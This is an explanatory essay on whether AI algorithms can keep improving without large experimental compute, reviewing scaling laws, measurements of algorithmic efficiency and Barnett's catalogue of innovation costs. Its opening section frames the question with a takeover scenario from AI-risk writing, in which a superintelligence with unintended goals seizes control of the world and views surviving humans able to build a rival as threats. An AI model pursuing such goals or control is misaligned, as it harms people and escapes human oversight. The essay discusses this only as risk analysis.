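# Whether AI algorithms can keep improving without large budgets for experiments

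## Why the question arises and how algorithmic progress is measured

Training an AI model takes a great deal of computation, but the amount needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen many times over since 2012. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress. It comes from better model designs, training procedures and data, and is separate from gains in chip speed. Most researchers agree that algorithmic progress has been fast. They disagree about what produces it, and especially about how much computation they must use on experiments to find a better method.

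The answer matters for forecasts of AI and for proposals to cap computing power. It also matters in a scenario that writers on AI risk have discussed for years, in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in every field, pursues goals its developers never intended, takes control of the world and leaves some people alive. The answer affects whether it would have a reason to go after them. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argues that a capable system with a goal is liable to treat anything that could interfere with that goal as a threat, even without a survival instinct. Survivors armed only with hunting rifles could do little to interfere, but humans would already have built one superintelligence, and survivors who could build a second with different goals might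 be a threat.

One reply is that the first superintelligence would have a long head start and could improve itself faster than any survivors could catch up. The strength of this reply depends partly on how much progress a handful of people could make with leftover chips. A group with one hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to build the original system could repeat the work only by running its machines for far longer or by using methods that need far less computation.

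Whether survivors could find such methods depends on where efficiency gains come from. On one view, they come from ideas, such as a better way to arrange a network, which a modest test is enough to confirm. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lends this view some support by cataloguing how much compute published innovations took to develop. On the other view, gains come from experiments, because most plausible ideas fail and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will, so whoever can run the most and the largest trials finds the most improvements. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a mild version of this view, noting that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to check their ideas. Survivors with a good library could keep improving their methods for as long as they had people able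 to think about them if gains come from ideas, but would have little more than the methods already in the library if gains come from experiments. Gains may well come from both, in which case the answer depends on how much each contributes.

### Using, re-tuning and finding

The question of whether a small group "could improve its algorithms" runs together three tasks of very different difficulty.

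A group can use a published method by reading the paper, writing or copying the code, and running it. The people who discovered the method have already paid for the failed attempts.

A group can also re-tune a published method for new conditions. Methods have settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much training changes a model's internal numbers at each step. The best settings depend on the model's size, the data and the hardware, so a group working in unusual conditions has to search for them again. That takes trials, though the group knows which settings to vary.

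Finding a new method is harder, because someone has to propose a change that nobody has shown to work and then establish that it does. The two views conflict here. Using or re-tuning a known method produces a real efficiency gain, which might be large for survivors, but that gain is not evidence that they could discover a new method.

### The basic measures

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Researchers count the total computation behind a model in FLOP. Hardware capacity is the number of operations per second that the available chips can do. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second does about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and eight of them running without a break for a year would do about 2.5 × 10^23. A group with little capacity can therefore accumulate a large total over time, but it cannot get the results of many large trials quickly.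 Barnett estimated both quantities for each innovation in the catalogue because limiting one does not necessarily limit the other.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict text. Published figures for training compute normally cover the run that produced the finished model. They leave out experimental compute, the computation researchers used beforehand to try out and check ideas. The disagreement between the two views is about this experimental compute.

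A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. The best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the amount of text it trains on. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and the data became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also links error to compute.

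With such a curve for an old method and another for a new one, researchers can express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new method reduces the training compute needed to match the old method's result. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain error and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4. The gain is scale-independent if it is still 4 in training runs a hundred times larger, and scale-dependent if it has grown to, say, 40. In the second case, someone who can afford only small runs will not observe most of the gain.

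*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced the measure and applied it to improvements made after the main training run. The method is to find a smaller model that, with the improvement, outperforms a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain, which can be calculated without training a new model.

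### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), working at OpenAI, measured progress more directly in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their fixed target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They trained a series of later designs from scratch, mostly from public code with its recommended settings, and counted the operations each one used to reach that accuracy.

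The number of training operations is the product of operations per image, images per pass through the data, and passes. AlexNet trained for 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed four, according to its designers, and used about half as many operations per image. The 22-fold reduction in passes and twofold reduction in operations per image give the headline result, a 44-fold fall in seven years, or a halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, the original pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have made training 11 times cheaper.

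The estimated 44-fold fall in training compute depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold fall. However, they think 44 is too low, because a comparison that begins with AlexNet leaves out AlexNet's own savings over earlier methods. In machine translation they found a faster trend, with a 61-fold fall in three years.

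Their study also shows how much re-tuning can do. At first, many of the models reached the target at the 31st pass, when the standard settings cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown made that drop gradual, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. They also shrank ResNet-50, a well-known design that was larger than such an easy target required, and raised its efficiency by a further factor of 2.1. Neither change required a new discovery, but the gains were as large as many that get a paper of their own.

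The 44-fold figure compares the compute used in final training runs and leaves out the compute used to discover the improvements. EfficientNet came partly from architecture search, in which a program tries many candidate designs and keeps the best. Hernandez and Brown point out that such searches widen the gap between the compute used for the final run and the compute used for development. Some other improvements narrow this gap because they let a model train well under a wider range of settings. Hernandez and Brown did not try to quantify either effect.

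### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated progress statistically rather than by retraining models, as the image study had done. They gathered published results for more than 400 language models on standard collections of text, and ran some evaluations themselves. About 231 models had the error score, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the analysis required. They fitted the scaling law above to these models, but let N and D count for more each year, at a constant rate, so that a given number of parameters or words in a later model could be worth several times as many in an earlier one. The fit gives that rate. They compared about 90 variants of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well the rest predicted it.

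An earlier version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference has the same central estimate of about eight months, but its 90% confidence interval is wider, at 2 to 22 months.

The most quoted number from this work is 22,000, the factor by which better methods supposedly cut the compute requirement from 2014 to 2023. Later papers tend to apply it to the full span of the dataset, which starts in 2012. Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation, and the data contain no gain of even 10,000. The figure is also extremely sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, halving the requirement every seven and a half months gives about 22,000, while halving it every eight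 months gives about 12,000. At 22 months, the slow end of the later interval, the total would be about 30.

In an appendix to the conference version, Ho and colleagues ran a simpler check. They picked two older models and traced how much compute later models needed to equal their scores. The halving times were roughly 12 and 17 months. Over nine years, those rates would cut the compute needed by a factor of somewhere between 90 and 600, which is much smaller than their main estimate. They did not rely on this method, which uses only a few models, but it is closer to what Hernandez and Brown did.

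Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that the formula behind the estimate treats every laboratory as having equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. One of the original study's authors, writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, conceded that this was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", but still estimated current progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, once later stages of training and better data are included. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes, on the basis of experiments, that a figure close to 22,000 applies to small training runs.

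Methods seem to have improved a lot, probably by a factor of two or more a year for those training large models. The 22,000-fold figure should not count as evidence in an argument about people with a few chips.

### Why the measurements do not settle the cause

Even a precise rate of algorithmic progress would not settle the dispute over ideas and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method of measuring this progress to the way economists measure productivity. Economists take the growth in output, subtract what extra labour and machinery can explain, and call the rest productivity. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement in AI that extra training compute does not explain, so it can include the effects of anything else that changed over the period.

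Better data may explain some of the measured progress, but Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether a model needed less text because its training method was better or because the text was. Their approach also cannot attribute gains to particular innovations. Hernandez and Brown do name likely sources of the 44-fold gain they measured, including batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range. But they ran only a few ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed, and otherwise relied on what the inventors had written about their own work.

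The larger difficulty is that efficiency, training compute and investment all grew at once. Over the nine years in which methods supposedly became 22,000 times more efficient, the compute in training runs grew about a million-fold, by the estimate that Ho and colleagues use, and new methods tended to arrive together with bigger models. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think rising investment was probably important in keeping progress at the pace they measured. The money could have helped by hiring more people to come up with ideas or by buying more chips to run experiments. The measured progress fits either explanation, and neither study recorded how much compute went into the experiments behind that progress.

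## How an efficiency gain is found, and why the size of experiments might matter

A new training method usually goes through several tests, each costing more than the last, before anyone uses it in a large training run. How far a small group can get depends on which tests it can afford and how often the cheap ones are right.

### From an idea to a full-size run

The process starts with a proposed change, such as a new way of combining signals inside a network. Researchers can reject some proposals using arithmetic, without training a model. For example, a change that triples the operations per word of training text saves computation only if it cuts the text the model needs by more than two-thirds. If researchers have no reason to expect that large a cut, they can reject the idea.

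Next, the researcher trains two small models, one with the change and one without. Training a 10-million-parameter model on 200 million words takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, which a chip performing 10^15 operations a second could in principle finish in 12 seconds. A run this small catches coding errors and changes that make training break down or make the model far worse. An improvement could easily be luck, though, and a method that fails at this size might still work in larger models.

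Researchers therefore repeat the comparison at a series of increasing sizes and fit a scaling law to each method's results. If the advantage shrinks steadily as the models grow, they can drop the idea before using much compute on it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of their 67-billion-parameter model from small models that used a thousandth of the compute. However, it also notes that small runs alone cannot establish that such predictions will hold at a larger size, so researchers still have to train larger models to check.

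The last step is a test near full size. It catches problems that may appear only at that scale, such as instability late in a long run, conflicts with other new methods, or failures in the software that divides the work among thousands of chips. The test is so expensive that few ideas reach it. A group that will never train a large model can skip this step, because it only needs to know whether a method works on the machines it has. That is easier to find out than whether the method works at the scale of a leading company.

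### The argument for ideas

Some improvements need almost no training runs. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises a standard calculation in language models so the chip moves less data between its slow and fast memory. The result is the same, so an engineer can predict the speed-up from the chip's specifications and confirm it by timing the code.

Gundlach and colleagues point out, though, that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so it produces no compute-equivalent gain. It lets the chip spend more of its time on useful work, which limits how much it can help. If a group's chips already reach 40% of their rated speed, even perfect software would make them only 2.5 times faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that developers put a lot of work into this kind of optimisation to keep the percentage of rated speed from falling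 as chips get faster and training spreads over more of them. A group with eight old chips would have less of that work to do.

Most other improvements do need a test, so the argument also requires that small runs can separate good ideas from bad ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that larger runs helped to verify several well-known advances but were not clearly essential. A careful analysis of how results changed across smaller runs would probably have been enough. The post adds that large advances are easier to notice, so researchers are likely to find them early and in small experiments.

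Some direct tests of this premise concern the choice of training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses more than 20,000 training runs to compare how candidate datasets rank when used to train small models and larger ones. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. At much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three small model designs in the study. A group that knew this could choose datasets more reliably with the same chips, although establishing it took a great many runs. It is less clear that lowering the learning rate would help in testing new network designs, which can change the best settings as well as the result.

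The last premise is that much better methods must exist, because the human brain uses one. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) notes that the brain has over 85 billion neurons, runs on about as much power as an electric shaver and learns from far fewer labelled examples than neural networks do. This is good evidence that today's methods are far from the limit, but weak evidence that a handful of people could find better ones, because evolution arrived at the brain through an enormous amount of trial and error, and the way the brain learns may depend on hardware very different from a computer chip. Learning from fewer examples also doesn't always save computation, since a method could need a hundredth of the text but do more than a hundred times as much work on each sentence.

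### The argument for experiments

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software, gives a sceptic's version of the claim that nobody can predict which ideas will work. Its own conclusion is fairly optimistic about getting round the problem.

There is reasonable evidence that it is hard to predict which research ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked AI models which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, even when a program looked up related papers for them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that many of the ideas that AI agents test bring no improvement, and that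 a large share of the compute goes into work the agents later discard.

Still, some prediction is possible. The same paper cites studies in which language models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models of 8 billion parameters on the outcomes of past research. Their forecasts held up when the researchers reworded the ideas, which suggests that the models relied on more than the wording. Better forecasts would reduce the number of experiments a group has to run. But these models learned from experiments other people had paid for, and it isn't obvious how much they would help with an idea unlike anything in the literature.

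Random variation can also hide a real improvement. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers end with slightly different scores, and the improvement can be smaller than that difference. Repeating each run averages out the noise, but detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that small models' benchmark accuracy is noisy or no better than guessing. A better measure can recover some of the information without more training runs. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small models' results can be used to choose training data for larger ones, found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer was usually at least as good a guide as its accuracy.

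Small runs can also give a clear answer that is wrong for larger models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varied how many times models trained on the same limited text. With text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower error after 36 repetitions than after 24, but a model with 80 million parameters had a clearly lower error after 24. More runs at the smaller size would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong choice for the larger model.

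The available hardware also affects which ideas look good. Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Most of their components existed by the end of the 1980s. One of these, backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter, was invented in 1963 and then reinvented twice. But ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications that networks rely on, and deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers repurposed graphics chips (GPUs) in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

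This history partly supports both sides. Good ideas went unused for decades because nobody could show that they worked, so ideas alone were not enough. But once the right chips existed, researchers could do a great deal with very few of them.

A group using leftover GPUs would be biased towards algorithms that suit today's hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs, which manufacturers have optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about language models. Because chips now suit Transformers, the network design behind most of these models, researchers may be neglecting text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps and might be better in the long run.

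A shortage of compute might also change what people look for. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (johnswentworth, 2023) discusses the 44-fold fall in the compute needed for image recognition. One commenter objected that most of the clever innovations would never have appeared if chips had stopped improving. Researchers short of compute would have spent their time on minor tweaks of no lasting value, or would have tested good ideas on too small a scale for anyone to notice. This is speculation, but the worry about tweaks is more serious than the worry about being ignored, which matters less to a group that only has to convince itself.

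*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known evidence that general methods using far more computation eventually beat programs built on human knowledge. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, after researchers had made some progress by building in human knowledge. However, Sutton's argument depends on computation getting steadily cheaper. He accepts that if the available compute were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. Survivors with a fixed stock of chips would be in roughly that position, so they could sensibly pursue tweaks that a large company would ignore. Sutton's examples suggest that these gains would come fairly soon and then level off.

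### Why a gain can grow with scale

Even without noise, small runs could be misleading if a gain changes with scale. Suppose the reducible error, which is the part of a model's error above the floor E in the scaling law, falls as aC^(−α) for the old method and as a′C^(−α′) for the new one, where C is training compute. The constants a and a′ set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and α′ set how quickly it falls.

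To find the compute-equivalent gain, let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches what the old method achieves with C:

a′C′^(−α′) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a′/a)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′)

The gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods then give parallel lines. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one accurate measurement would then be enough to find the gain. But accuracy is hard to get. With both exponents at 0.10, a gain of 1.1 lowers the reducible error by only 1%, and even a doubling of efficiency lowers it by less than 7%, so random variation can easily hide a useful improvement.

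If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. For example, if α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10, then 1 − α/α′ is 0.2, and each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. Suppose that in a small test at 10^16 FLOP, the new method is only half as efficient as the old one, a gain of 0.5. At 10^22 FLOP, after six tenfold steps, the gain is 0.5 × 10^1.2, or about 8. Anyone who judged the method by the small test alone would have rejected it and missed this improvement.

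Gundlach and colleagues warn that some real methods may be like this, making small models worse even though they would make large ones better. The Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM, an older design for processing text, also grew with scale, though the Transformer was already ahead in small runs.

In the example, a series of small runs on one chip would be enough to show that the new method overtakes the old one as runs get larger. The new method catches up at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and by 10^18 FLOP it has a gain of about 1.26. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second could complete a run of 10^18 FLOP in 17 minutes at full speed.

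Predicting the eventual size of the gain is much harder. If α′ were 0.09 instead of 0.10, the gain at 10^22 FLOP would be about 2.3, and if it were 0.11, the gain would be about 22. A researcher would have to measure the exponents very precisely in small runs to tell these cases apart.

A small group should worry most about curves that cross at a scale far larger than it can run. If the methods in the example became equally efficient only at 10^22 FLOP, the new one would be 16 times less efficient at 10^16. A careful researcher might notice that the gap narrowed with scale, but few people would persist with an idea that looked so bad. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that large runs reduce the skill needed to recognise a good idea. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that if most breakthroughs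 bring larger benefits at larger scales, the past pace of progress has depended on moving to those scales.

The formula also covers gains that shrink with scale, where α′ is smaller than α. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Companies planning very large runs have little reason to look for methods that help only small ones, so some of these methods may remain for a small group to find.

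### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

All these comparisons assume that both methods' settings, called hyperparameters, are well chosen. A new method can look worse than an old one only because people have spent years finding the best learning rate for the old one. The best settings also change with a model's size, and searching for them directly on large models would be extremely expensive.

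*Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width, the number of units in each hidden layer, rose from 256 to 8,192. This happens because each unit sums the signals from all the units in the previous layer. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the width. Training then changes the parameters in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows in proportion to the width. The same learning rate therefore has a much larger effect on a wide network than on a narrow one.

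A set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or μP, lets researchers search for good training settings on a small model and copy them to a large one. It scales each layer's starting parameters and learning rate by a power of the network's width, so that a training step has about the same effect on a layer at any width. With Adam, a common procedure for updating parameters, the learning rate for the middle layers is inversely proportional to the width. *Tensor Programs V* used settings from a model with 40 million parameters to beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used only 7% as much compute as the main pretraining run.

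This is a good example of mathematics replacing large experiments, but only a group of settings carries over from small models to large ones. A researcher cannot use the rules to predict whether a new method that works in a small model will work in a large one. Even for settings, the theory covers only changes in width. The evidence that settings carry over across changes in depth, batch size (how much data the model processes per step) and length of training comes only from experiments on Transformers. Some settings do not carry over at all, including weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training.

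Later work has found further limits. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) noted that most of the original tests had been fairly small. It was unclear whether the best settings stayed the same in very large models, and finding out would require extensive searches at large scale. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which the method worked mainly in the early stages of training, unless researchers also adjusted the weight decay.

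The alternative is to fit a curve. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using 5% of the usual amount of text per trial, and fitted a formula for the best learning rate at any size. A group can do this for a new design that no theory covers, but each design takes 88 short runs. The approach also assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested sizes, and it covers only the settings the researchers thought to vary. Gundlach and colleagues concede that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the differences they measured between old and new designs.

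Fitted scaling laws can also be wrong about bigger choices, such as how much text to train on. An influential 2020 scaling law, based partly on small models, recommended too little for large ones. Most scaling laws predict pretraining error, which changes smoothly with model size. Abilities that emerge only in larger models are harder to predict, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. If every small model scores zero on a task, a researcher has no trend to extrapolate.

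## How much compute the published innovations took

Papers that introduce a training method usually describe the experiments behind it, so a reader can estimate how much compute those experiments used. Barnett, who works at MIRI, did this for 36 pretraining innovations. The study was presented as initial work at a 2025 workshop on AI governance, but it is still the most direct attempt to find out how much compute discoveries have taken.

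### How Barnett built the catalogue

Barnett started with two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their developers had published extensive details of the training. Both models built on earlier ones, so Barnett also searched two previous versions of Llama and one of DeepSeek. An innovation qualified if the developers used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. This rule excluded widely cited papers that had not improved a leading model.

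For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations for every model trained in the original paper, including ablations. Some researchers supplied figures by correspondence. Barnett gives hardware capacity in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

The catalogue has six categories. Architecture (8 innovations) covers the design of the network, and training (6) covers how the network is adjusted. Data and tokenization (4) covers choosing text and splitting it into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Efficiencies (7) make each training step use fewer computing resources, for example by using less precise numbers. Scaling training (9) covers dividing the work among many chips. Scaling laws (2) covers experiments on how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text.

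These eight entries show how much the costs vary:

| Innovation | Date | What it does | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Network design behind most language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW | November 2017 | Version of Adam that handles weight decay separately | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| ZeRO | October 2019 | Splits the memory needed for training among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
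| Rotary embeddings | February 2021 | Give the model information about word order | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | March 2022 | Balance model size against amount of text | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Moves less data within the chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | Uses a few of many small sub-networks for each token | 1.19 × 10^23 | Unknown |
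| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Some of the older experiments were very small. At full rated speed, the hardware in the table could have done all the computation for AdamW in 15 hours, rotary embeddings in 27 hours, and the Transformer in five and a half days.

The catalogue's figures are rough, as the Transformer's entry shows. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, describes training on one machine with eight P100 chips for 12 hours for the base model and 3.5 days for a larger one. It estimates the compute at 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the base model and 2.3 × 10^19 for the larger one by multiplying training time by chip speed. It also reports 18 variants of the base model. If each variant took about as much compute as the base model, all the reported runs would total about 8.6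 × 10^19 FLOP, twice the catalogue's figure. A factor of two matters little because the entries that needed training runs range from 2 × 10^18 to nearly 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Why some innovations needed many chips but few operations

Nine of the 36 innovations used so few operations that Barnett lists the total as negligible. One is SentencePiece, a program for splitting text into tokens. The other eight make a calculation more efficient without changing its result. Timing a few training steps is enough to check such a method, as with FlashAttention. But most of the eight divide work among chips, and measuring how well they do that requires having the chips.

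*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train models that do not fit in one chip's memory. Training with Adam typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold the latest estimate of how to change it, and 12 hold Adam's records. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs at least 24 gigabytes, although the parameters alone take three. When several chips train a model together, each usually processes different text but keeps a full copy of these values. ZeRO gives each chip only a part of them. In its complete form, ZeRO cuts the memory needed per chip to one sixty-fourth when there are 64 chips, but the chips communicate 50% more.

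Rajbhandari and colleagues tested a partial version of ZeRO on 400 V100 chips, which together performed about 15 × 10^15 operations a second. A minute at that speed uses 9 × 10^17 FLOP, about 2% of the Transformer's total. The large number of chips was harder to do without, because a team with eight could not have observed that each doubling between 64 and 400 chips more than doubled the speed.

The most demanding of the nine, a 2021 combination of several ways to split up a model, needed the equivalent of about 1,500 A100 chips. A small group could not have developed it, but would also have had no use for it. Like FlashAttention, methods of this kind produce no compute-equivalent gain. They belong in a catalogue of what AI companies use, but they provide little evidence about how much compute it takes to discover a way to train with fewer operations.

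### What a cap on compute would have blocked

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under each of two caps on compute. One cap was the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The other was the capacity of eight H100 chips, or about 8,000 TFLOP/s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

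The appendix confirms that 21 of the 36 innovations used no more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP. However, 12 of those 21 only do the same calculation more efficiently. Of the 23 innovations that change the calculation itself, only nine (39%) stayed within that limit, including the Transformer, AdamW and rotary embeddings.

The share also falls sharply over time. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed 13 of the 15 innovations from before 2022, eight of the 13 from 2022 and 2023, and none of the eight from 2024. The overall figure of about half therefore combines a high share in the early years with a share of zero in 2024. The 2024 innovation that used the least compute, a way of spreading work evenly among a model's sub-networks, took 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP.

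The hardware result has weaker support, because Barnett could find a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Thirteen of those are clearly below the cap of eight H100s, and a fourteenth is almost exactly at it. None of the innovations from 2024 has a hardware figure. All the innovations without one, except SentencePiece, used at least 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, so the share under the cap would probably be lower if the data were complete.

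Researchers could also get round a hardware cap by running their chips for longer. Eight H100s at full rated speed could repeat the Chinchilla experiments in the catalogue in about five months. The effect of a cap on operations depends on what it applies to. Barnett compares the cap with the total operations across all the runs in a paper, but a rule might instead limit each run or set a monthly budget. Either rule would have allowed more of the innovations.

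If a cap did prevent about half of all innovations, it would seriously slow progress, assuming the innovations were equally valuable and nobody found substitutes. Even then, a lot of progress would continue, so the cap would not stop it.

### Rising costs

Among entries with more than negligible totals, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The computation chips provided per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices explain a small part of the increase, and spending on the experiments must have roughly doubled each year.

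If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs training runs will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might then slow progress, according to Barnett. They would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute companies used to train leading models in 2025.

It isn't clear that innovations now need this much compute. Researchers may have used more because they had more, and Barnett finds that papers with more hardware also tended to use more operations. Or researchers may have first found the improvements that needed little compute. The catalogue cannot separate these explanations. A group with a few chips might manage with far less compute if researchers were just using what they had, but it might find very little if most of the improvements that need little compute have already been found.

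The published experiments have also become smaller relative to the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, compared with 2.53-fold growth in the catalogue. Finding an innovation thus took more compute over time, but a smaller share of the compute used to train the model it was meant to improve.

### What the totals leave out

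Barnett's totals cover only the experiments that reached the final paper, so they miss failed attempts and early exploration. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that such omissions are common. It surveyed researchers who were first authors on papers about large general-purpose models, and for 140 papers it compared the number of chips the researcher reported using with the number stated in the paper. The researcher reported more chips than the paper did in 46% of cases, fewer in 15%, and the same number in 39%. Some respondents suggested that the additional chips had gone to experiments left out of the paper.

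The survey does not show how much compute is missing, because someone can use twice as many chips for a tenth of the time. Most respondents were academics. Hao and colleagues also found that accepted papers used a median of four chips, but only about 13% of the papers they collected were about pretraining, and those used significantly more. Inside companies, experiments take far more compute than final training runs, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that it is unclear what kinds of experiments these are.

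*Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), a more recent paper, describes an automated search for better AI methods and reports the compute for the whole process, including rejected candidates. The search tested proposals on small subsets of the training data and fully trained only those that passed. For language-model pretraining, five parallel searches and their final tests took thousands of chip-hours. The exact figure is secret under company policy, but 1,000 to 10,000 chip-hours would take eight chips between five days and seven weeks. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, the total would be at most 3.6 × 10^21 to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is more than most of the older innovations in the catalogue appear to have used, but less than the published experiments for Chinchilla or DeepSeekMoE. This is only one search, and the compute it used doesn't measure how valuable its discoveries were.

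Barnett also leaves out the compute used for earlier work. The Transformer paper compared its results with those of older translation systems, the most compute-intensive of which had taken 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, 30 times the catalogue's total for the Transformer. The paper also used byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens that has its own entry in the catalogue at 9 × 10^18 FLOP. This omission matters for estimating how much compute past progress took, but much less for estimating how much a group that already has the literature would need for the next discovery.

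Third, the catalogue sometimes leaves out tests at larger scale. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text. They tested the answer by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher (5.76 × 10^23 FLOP). This run alone used more than five times the catalogue's total for the project, so Barnett must have left it out.

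*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts design, in which a network contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few for each token. The design splits the experts into smaller ones so that the model can combine them more flexibly. Choosing two experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing eight out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. The design also keeps some experts active for every token, to hold knowledge that all the others would otherwise have to learn.

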